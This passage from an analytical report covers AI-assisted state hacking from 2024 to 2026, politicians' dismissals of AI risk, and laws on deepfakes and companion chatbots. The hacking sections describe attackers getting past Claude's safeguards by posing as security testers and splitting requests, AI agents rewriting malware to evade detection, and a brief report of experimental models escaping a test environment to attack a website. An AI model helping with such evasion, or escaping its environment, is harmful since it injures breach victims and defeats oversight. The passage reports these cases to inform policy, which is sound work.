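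The comparison with closed models is less reassuring than the one with DeepSeek's models. Attackers cannot freely use the strongest closed models, because developers watch for misuse and block it, so a weaker open model can still give criminals new capabilities. And if closed models keep improving, Moonshot's limit of staying three months behind them permits a more dangerous release each time.

The removal is also not permanent, because other people can fine-tune the model on security material, and its programming skill makes this easier. Anyone could download the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

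## State hackers and language models, 2024 to 2026

Hacking, the danger Moonshot tried to limit in its open model, is the only feared harm whose documented cases went from routine to serious within three years. In 2023 Clifford warned of large AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Biden listed automated hacking among the dangers of powerful models. The first publicly documented uses of AI by government hackers were much less serious.

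### Five groups in February 2024

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had acted against five government-linked hacking groups. OpenAI linked two of them to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to Campus Technology's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* (2024), the groups had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming.

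Forest Blizzard, a group backed by the Russian military, used language models to research satellite and radar technology that may have been relevant to the war in Ukraine. Microsoft found that the groups commonly researched possible victims, improved their scripts and got help with foreign languages. It described the activity as "incremental early moves".

The hackers used a chatbot much as office workers did, to save time on reading and writing, and none of this was a new kind of attack. It could still do some harm, because the North Korean group was known for impersonating universities, and better English makes an email from a fake professor more convincing. But recipients could not tell whether a model had helped write such an email.

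The companies acted only against the groups' use of one provider's models, although the article's title suggests that they shut down the hackers. A group that loses its access can open new accounts or switch to another model.

### Signs of change in 2025

In 2025, an FBI official described similar uses and said China and criminal groups were using AI most widely. TechSpot reported that criminals used it to make fake business profiles and write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files.

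Signs of more serious use had appeared by the summer. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency warned that Russia was using AI to direct some of its attacks, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). In June Anthropic found a case of "vibe hacking", in which an intruder tells an AI system roughly what to achieve and lets it work out the commands. People still closely directed that operation.

According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, Google found that the tools available late that year were not very successful and were still being tested. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that one group had got such a tool to work at least some of the time. Both findings can be right, because a government with money and skilled staff may succeed with a technology that most criminals cannot yet use.

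### The Chinese campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of a state using AI to hack. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organisations.

Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means four or five, about one attempt in seven worked.

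The hackers had built a system that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. People and the model shared the work roughly like this:

1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude surveyed the target's computer systems and looked for weaknesses.
3. Claude prepared a way to exploit a weakness, and a person decided whether to go ahead.
4. Once inside, Claude looked for passwords and other ways to reach more systems, and a person approved the important steps.
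5. Claude sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and a person decided what to take.

Claude's training should have made it refuse. The hackers got round that training partly by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, a legitimate job that involves many of the same tasks.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual tasks that make up an attack. It based the figure on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The AI accounted for about 96% of the time spent on that stage, but the person made the decision to attack. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign.

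Someone also had to design the system that kept Claude supplied with tasks, which takes skill, and the 80–90% figure probably excludes that work. Most of the other software consisted of ordinary, freely available security-testing tools, so the group's main achievement was getting them to work together with little supervision.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

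Outsiders have several reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain how it had traced the group to the Chinese state. It also published no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the hackers used, that would have let other security firms look for the same intruders. The day after publication, it corrected the claim in its summary that Claude made "thousands of requests per second". Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

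The claim that the campaign happened is more credible than the exact percentages. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its models were powerful and its investigators alert, and it used the case to argue that defenders need Claude too. But it also admitted that attackers had used its product to break into real organisations, and it volunteered the errors that made the attack less impressive.

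### Cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic published a much longer list of cases in September 2026, in the same report that described the five biology cases. By then, the method it had seen in one state campaign had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated.

| Attackers, as Anthropic described them | Organisations targeted | Some of what they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email records from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
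| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 | Students' personal data; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | No total given | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Access to at least 14 organisations; about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions |

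The activist, working alone, got into a third of the targets, compared with roughly one in seven for the Chinese group in September 2025. The higher success rate does not show greater skill, since political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. The activist still did considerable harm by combining the stolen records with data from older breaches and building a website where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

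Attacks had also become faster. In one of the criminal cases, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. Defenders had long relied on detection to force attackers to rebuild their tools by hand.

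Anthropic also gave reasons not to exaggerate the AI's role. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step.

It found no entirely new type of attack in any of the hacking cases, which relied on familiar means such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. However, the Changsha group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the activist exploited an undocumented weakness in popular website software.

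The hackers did all this with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reported no hacking with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Safeguards on the other models worked unevenly. When one Iranian hacker asked for openly malicious help, Claude refused nine times in ten, but it refused less reliably when the same person split the work into smaller requests.

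### Weapons software in Yemen

The September report also covered users trying to build missiles, whom Anthropic placed in northern Yemen. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) added that the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, control the territory. The location suggests Houthi involvement but does not prove that the Houthis ran the project.

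The group used Claude in place of human software engineers on three guided-weapons projects, one of them a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 km. It gave several copies of Claude different roles, such as writing code and checking it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude to ask why the test had failed. Anthropic had no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, which makes the case a near miss at most. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation software that they could run without Claude, so the ban may not have ended their work.

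### The rise in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking and cyber defence within months. For a while the prediction looked premature. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

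Six weeks later, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted on 3 November that experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

On 24 November the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may not conflict, because attacks with AI tools can increase while the total number of attacks on software flaws stays about the same. Reports may also have taken weeks to reach the centre. In that case, someone who checked at the start of November would have found few attacks recorded for September and October, even though AI-assisted attacks had already increased.

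Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, wrote that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks to the agency involving software that security professionals had designed to test defences. Attackers ran it on cheap open models or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

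These tools searched more thoroughly than human attackers, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. The NCSC also stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, that the attacks were "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It warned that future tools might be quieter.

The centre had forecast something close to this. In an earlier assessment, NCSC analysts thought it almost certain that by 2027 AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would mean more attacks on systems that had not been updated. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) took the same view, that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient but was unlikely to change their goals.

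Old hacking techniques can do a lot of new damage if AI makes them cheap enough, even when the attacks are only "faster and cheaper, not novel". Suppose breaking into a small firm takes £5,000 of an expert's time and yields data worth £2,000, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to £100, the same break-in becomes profitable, and so do thousands like it. Anthropic made a similar argument about targets that were previously not worth attacking.

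Kapoor and Narayanan found that fake election content was cheap to make even without AI, and that the hard part was persuading people. Hacking is different because skilled labour was a large part of its cost, and AI can now do much of that work.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools on federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

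The warning is good evidence that such attacks were happening, but weak evidence of how much damage they did. It is also easy to blame AI for failures it did not cause. Skinner noted that a series of technology failures had hit Microsoft platforms and federal agencies in the preceding weeks, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

### How companies know who is using their models

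Much of the public evidence on hackers' use of AI comes from the companies that sell it, and they gather this evidence in roughly the same way. Automated systems flag suspicious requests, investigators read the conversations and look for connected accounts, and the company bans the users and publishes some of the cases. One Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This method has at least three weaknesses.

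AI companies can see only how their own services are used. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not see what the Chinese group did outside Claude, though it thought the pattern probably held for other companies' models. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not appear in any company's records. The 832 accounts also leave out any hackers who used Claude without being detected, so they cannot show the total number of hackers.

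Anthropic also decides which cases to publish. It wrote that its September cases were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they do not show how common such attacks are. If each report is more alarming than the last, attacks may be getting worse, or investigators may be getting better at finding the worst ones.

Finally, the company has to infer who its users are. The evidence for the Russian group included a Russian-speaking operator and methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage, all of which matched earlier public reporting on a known group. Such clues are useful but can mislead. The French-speaking activist worked for a month through access keys stolen from other customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers.

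A skilled attack used to suggest that a government was behind it, but AI has weakened that clue too. The Changsha group ran what Anthropic called a sustained espionage operation, yet two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for jobs at a Chinese security company. Outsiders could reasonably disagree about whether to count them as state hackers.

Outsiders also have trouble checking any of this. After the September report, The National (2026) quoted a social media user, not an expert, who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair because, as Volz noted, the report did not name the parties involved.

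Some of the evidence can be checked, however. Anthropic published technical traces for several hacking cases, which it had not done in November 2025. Two months before Anthropic's publication, Microsoft had separately described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests.

The NCSC's November statement is especially useful because it drew on reports from the organisations under attack, which do not depend on what an AI company detects or chooses to disclose. However, victims may not be able to tell whether an intruder used AI at all. By late 2026 company records and victims' reports agreed, and together they are much stronger evidence than either would be alone.

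### What the early record could show

Two companies found the five groups disclosed in February 2024 among the users of one company's models, and nobody knew how many others there were. Still, the disclosure probably gave an accurate description of what the models of the time were useful for, since later investigators have not uncovered an AI-run espionage campaign from that period.

The record showed that hackers were interested and that the tools were weak. It was a poor guide to the future because the interest was unlikely to fade and the tools improved quickly. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to features that had been absent or rudimentary a year earlier, such as the ability to work through a long series of tasks and to operate other software. Later tests on simulated networks also showed rapid improvement.

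Public reports also lagged behind events. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign two months after detecting it, and some of the activity in its September 2026 report was about nine months old. At the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, seven months before Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign, public reports of state hackers using AI mostly covered research, translation and basic scripts.

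## How officials cited the absence of AI disasters

When JD Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025, no AI disaster had happened and the known cases of state hacking were minor. He argued mainly from opportunity, and he did not claim in any of his four main points that a forecast had failed. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers.

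Vance argued about the drawbacks of rules, but his four points don't include an estimate of the danger, which a listener would need to judge whether the rules were worth those drawbacks. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". That is also a complaint about attitude, since people can be afraid of something that is really dangerous.

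Other American politicians did use the absence of disasters, in three arguments:

- People predicted a harm, and it did not happen.
- Nobody has evidence that the harm will happen.
- Earlier scares about other things were false, so this one probably is too.

| Date | Official | What the official said had failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probably September 2023 | Senator Ted Cruz | Old panics about cars, typewriters and weaving machines |
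| 31 July 2024 | Senator Ted Cruz | Any actual damage of an "existential" kind |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom | Analysis of AI's capabilities to support one particular bill |
| 9 August 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The forecast that one model would race ahead of all the others |
| 14 and 21 September 2026 | President Donald Trump | Warnings about the climate |

Politicians do not always give their real reasons, so these statements mainly show what each speaker thought would persuade people. All the speakers are American, so their statements are little evidence of how ministers in Britain, Canada, Australia or the EU argued. Britain, for example, said it refused to sign the Paris text because the text did too little on national security, a reason unrelated to the absence of AI disasters.

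### A runaway model that did not appear

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He posted this on 9 August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The Marginal Revolution blog entry *David Sacks is correct* quoted the post in full and endorsed it.

Sacks was referring to the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model becomes good enough to improve itself, leaves every rival behind and quickly turns into a "godlike superintelligence". He pointed to three things that did not fit. The leading models had similar scores on the same tests. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he said should be impossible once one of them had taken off. Models were also specialising, some in coding and others in mathematics, whereas under the theory, one model would be best at everything.

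Sacks' post mainly argued that one model was unlikely to dominate the rest, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The post did not cite an absence of deaths from AI, and it did not mention biological weapons, hacking or elections. Sacks borrowed part of his case from another investor, Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a "balance of power" among many combinations of people and AI. Sacks also wrote twice that the situation might change.

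Sacks's observations are good evidence that no take-off had started by August 2025, but much weaker evidence that none would. A model can only begin to improve itself rapidly once it can do the work of AI researchers, and Sacks argued in the same post that models could do little without people to prompt them heavily and check their output. If he was right, the condition for a take-off had not yet been met, so the absence of one could not test the theory.

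The phrase "doomer narratives" also covers much more than the runaway model. If five companies have models of about equal ability, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, as Sacks said, but someone who wants help with a virus can try all five companies' models. Sacks also welcomed open models that offer 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, which their developers cannot recall after release.

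The forecasts that looked bad that month were mostly the industry's own. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in late 2024 that companies might achieve AGI in 2025, and that Elon Musk had said 2025 or 2026. GPT-5 was a smaller advance than many people expected, and Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" that summer. Connor Leahy, one of the more worried forecasters, had put the chance of AGI by 2027 or 2028 at only 30%. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* replied to Sacks that capabilities were still advancing fast, and predicted that talk of a slowdown would make preparing for powerful AI seem less urgent.

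Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, apparently went further than Sacks. According to a critical blog post, *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, he wrote on Twitter that the idea of imminent AGI had been "disproven". The critic compared this to hearing a warning about Covid in November 2019 and calling it a false alarm in February 2020 because you knew nobody with the disease. The comparison is a fair reply to "disproven", but it does not show that AI is like Covid, since people who warn about something harmless could make the same comparison.

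Sacks also co-hosts the podcast All-In, whose episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* came out on 31 May 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a hostile summary, reports the hosts claiming that the concerns raised at the first safety summit "have been discredited". They also agreed that the risks were real and had not arrived yet. It is unclear which host said this, so it may not have been Sacks. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because the governments at Bletchley wrote of "potential" harm, which is roughly a real risk that has not arrived yet.

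### Damage that nobody had seen

Ted Cruz of Texas was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee when it met on 31 July 2024 to vote on several AI bills. In prepared remarks, published in the committee's press release *Sen. Cruz*, he accused some entrepreneurs of hyping AI as uniquely powerful and dangerous, and added that "these existential dangers are all theoretical; we've never actually seen such damage from AI". At a hearing three weeks earlier, according to another committee release, he had accused the Biden administration of relying on "hysterical, doomsday prophecies" to justify federal control.

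Cruz was right that nobody had seen such damage. But the absence of human extinction is no evidence of how large the danger was, because senators could only meet in a world where it had not happened. The absence of lesser disasters, such as an attack that kills thousands, is some evidence of lower risk, but the best-known warnings of 2023 did not predict one before mid-2024.

Cruz preferred to legislate on harms that already had victims rather than on what the models could do. With the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, he sponsored the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes of real people. He said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *‘We Must Do Both’*, from September 2025, that such images had increased by more than 3,000% the year before. Waiting for victims works tolerably well when a harm comes in thousands of separate cases, because lawmakers can learn from the early ones, but it works badly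 when the first case would be a catastrophe. Cruz himself made an exception in July 2024, when he accepted that Congress could guard against "cybersecurity vulnerabilities" immediately, although AI-assisted hacking was still minor.

Despite his argument, the Senate Commerce Committee approved several of the bills that day, including the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to its *Executive Session* (2024).

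### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Two months later Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill aimed at preventing AI catastrophes. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

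In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Unlike Cruz, he did not say that predicted harms had failed to arrive.

Newsom saw no evidence that the bill covered the right models. It selected them by their cost and the amount of computing used to train them. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which presumably means tracking capability indicators over time, and officials can do that even in a year without AI disasters.

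Newsom's objection to the threshold was reasonable, since training cost is only a rough guide to danger, and Biden's own order used computing power only until officials settled on something better. But the objection does not justify the veto. If a law misses some dangerous models, lawmakers can extend it to them without exempting the large ones in the meantime. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the biggest models might give the public a "false sense of security". That could happen, but he offered no evidence for it, even though he was asking for evidence himself.

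Wiener replied in a press release, rejecting any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He said that leading AI experts had helped write it and that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks as real and rapidly increasing. Expert opinion is not the kind of measurement Newsom wanted either. However, the bill would have produced some useful information, because developers would have had to show the state their safety plans. Casper and colleagues criticize governments that put off disclosure rules for lack of evidence, so their complaint applies quite well to this veto.

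Newsom also expected federal bodies, including the US AI Safety Institute, to supply evidence-based guidance. Trump revoked Biden's AI order less than four months later. California passed its transparency law in 2025.

### Typewriters, the climate and the Mayan calendar

Cruz made a different argument in an earlier statement, probably in September 2023, for a hearing on AI transparency. He recalled public fear of cars, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines, and said that panics about new technology had "generally not borne out".

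If most warnings about new technologies turn out to be wrong, people have a reason to start out sceptical of the next one. But finding out whether most are wrong requires a fair list, and Cruz picked only cases that suited his argument. He left out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the warnings were right. Even his example of cars fits poorly, because cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and governments responded with driving licences, seat belts and crash standards.

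The think tanks whose statements Cruz attached to his own did not base their arguments on false alarms, at least in the excerpts the Senate Commerce Committee published with his remarks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation wanted governments to tolerate as much risk from AI as from other products. R Street warned that many audits would be obsolete before auditors finished them. The libertarian Cato Institute opposed broad rules but accepted rules against particular harms that were certain or highly likely to be "catastrophic or irreversible".

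Donald Trump took the comparison with earlier scares much further. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, Trump published six posts on his social network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him as saying he was breaking the hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into American cities. He called this hoax wilder than the Russia investigation of his first term or "the Global Warming Scam". On 21 September, he wrote that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming", and added that "nobody was dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

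The failed predictions Trump listed in these posts were about the climate, Russia and Ukraine. He did not name an AI prediction that had already proved wrong, so his case depends entirely on comparing AI predictions with the ones he listed.

The first problem with Trump's comparison is that the climate warnings have not failed. NASA, under his own administration, says that the Earth is not cooling, and *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* (Walker, 2026) says that climate change has killed millions of people. The twelve-year figure seems to come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that the world had to cut emissions by almost half by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. That was a deadline for action, like Anthropic's eighteen months, and it was still about four years away when Trump wrote.

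Most of the people warning about AI are not the people who warned about climate change. Dossier's commentary *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* gives one real example of someone who did both, Bill McKibben, who wrote an early book on climate change and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. But the best-known signatories were AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. Someone who was wrong about the climate could also still be right about AI. A poor record is a reason to trust a forecaster less, but it doesn't help determine whether a model can break into a bank.

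The word "hoax" implies deliberate deceit, but forecasters can be wrong without lying. The timing was also poor, because OpenAI had reported only weeks earlier that experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked another company's website. Trump did qualify his position. "We will be careful," he wrote on 21 September, and he said the Department of Justice could rein things in if necessary. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a new frontier model had led some of his officials to reconsider their dismissal of AI safety.

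The same day, the R Street Institute published Marc Hyden's op-ed *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026). It starts with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly set the end of the world for 21 December 2012, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". Hyden then quotes two AI warnings whose deadlines had not yet passed. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and one of Coxon's colleagues had put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

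Hyden left readers to decide whether Trump or the AI industry was right, and concluded that companies should regulate themselves. To show that companies take safety seriously, Hyden cited Anthropic's discovery that foreign adversaries had tried to use its models to build weapons. That is some evidence that companies look for misuse, but also that people attempt it, which makes the title's comparison with the Mayan calendar harder to defend.

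### Accusations about motive

Several of these politicians also said that the people warning about AI had something to gain. Cruz described AI companies that exaggerate the danger, place former employees in government to write the rules, and are then protected from smaller competitors. Vance suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their rivals.

Sacks also blamed donors for public distrust of AI. In November 2025 he attributed it to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also collected many of the best-known quotations predicting AI doom. She traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI's existential risks to a small circle of donors, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China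 but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure.

Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that when a new wave of warnings came in September 2026, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested it was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Days later, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

Funding can explain why people often hear a warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. The gap between the Chinese and American polls could have many causes, including how freely people criticise a technology their government promotes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement many of the donors belong to, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. If the donors had created the public's fears, those fears should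 be closer to the donors' own.

The critics also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the White House, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

Cruz and Trump also disagreed about what the companies wanted. Cruz thought AI companies asked for regulation because it would protect them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). If Trump was right about the cost, the executives were asking for something that would hurt them, which is a reason to think they were sincere. Cruz's explanation is more plausible for paperwork that a large company can easily afford and a start-up cannot.

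## The move of policy towards harms that did occur

In July 2024, Ted Cruz dismissed AI's existential dangers as theoretical. According to the text that the Senate Commerce Committee published, he asked instead for "incremental and targeted" laws and offered his own bill against sexual deepfakes as "a tailored solution to a real problem". Over the next two years, politicians in several countries took roughly this approach. They delayed some of the broader AI rules or let them lapse, and passed narrow ones to protect the kinds of people AI had already hurt.

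### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make nude pictures of girls at his school, one of them aged 14, and spread them on Snapchat. Girls at a New Jersey high school had a similar experience the same month. Cruz took up the Texas case, and in June 2024 he and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act. It had 16 co-sponsors by the end of July. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

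The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Websites and social networks must remove these images within 48 hours of a victim's request and try to delete copies. Fortune (2025) reported that Melania Trump had backed the bill and that critics thought its language was broad enough to lead to censorship. ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform* (2025) explains that the Act gave adults protections like those a voluntary removal tool already offered minors.

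This law places most duties on platforms that host images and almost none on companies that only train models. Platforms had a year to set up their removal process, so the removal requirement did not yet apply when the largest known case began.

### Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account there, and in late 2025 users could ask it to alter photographs of real people. On 31 December Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

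The reporters used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of three million sexualised images, including those of men and children. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its total covers much more than nudes. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated about 23,000 overall. Allowing for sampling error alone, that figure could be between 19,000 and 28,000. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

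Regulators responded quickly. Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. India, Malaysia and the United States also started inquiries, and several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it said it would stop all users from prompting the Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

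Ofcom began the British investigation twelve days after Musk's post. The American commerce department had taken nine months to produce its 2024 report on open-weight models, which recommended watching and waiting. Ofcom could move faster because it had victims, pictures and a company to write to. But the investigation did not end quickly. In February Ofcom was explaining the limits of its powers over AI chatbots, and in October it was still publishing updates on the investigation.

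### Chatbots and young people

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death. Both families said their sons had come to depend on a chatbot that made things worse. These are one side's claims, and it is very hard to establish what part a chatbot played in a suicide, but legislators acted before the courts had decided.

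Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025. California went further with SB 243, a companion-chatbot law that Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

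On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the bots could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. He thought the bill might amount to a ban on minors using these products.

### Fraud and jobs

Fraud has real victims too, including large companies. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated colleagues. Yet fraud led to far less new AI law than sexual images did, partly because tricking someone out of money was already a crime, whatever the tools, whereas many places had no law that clearly covered fake nudes. Kraus found no mention of deepfake fraud in the G7's 2025 statement on AI.

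AI's effect on jobs was widely discussed but led to little legislation. In 2024, G7 ministers agreed a plan for bringing AI into workplaces, with repeated references to the risks. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI, which would only measure the problem. Nobody can point to one event that began the problem, and it is often unclear whether a particular person lost a job because of AI or a weak market.

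### What made some harms easy to legislate on

Sexual deepfakes had four things in their favour, and the other harms had fewer of them.

- **Identifiable victims.** A 14-year-old can tell a senator what happened to her. The victims of a future pandemic cannot, and a person whom hiring software rejected may never find out.
- **A simple remedy.** "Take it down within 48 hours" fits in a sentence, and anyone can see whether a website has done it.
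- **Support from both parties.** Conservatives could treat the subject as one of decency and protecting children, progressives as one of violence against women.
- **Little cost to leading developers.** Most of the large AI companies already tried to block such images, so a ban mainly hurt firms that did not.

The two Californian chatbot bills are close to a test of the last point. Both concerned the same kind of victim and reached Governor Newsom in the same week, and the one that threatened to take a product away from a whole group of customers failed. This is only one case, and the stricter bill may also have been badly drafted. But California's transparency law for frontier developers, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier, also fits the pattern. It was not a response to existing victims, but it mainly required companies to publish and report information, while the bill he vetoed in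 2024 exposed them to liability.

### One European law that did both

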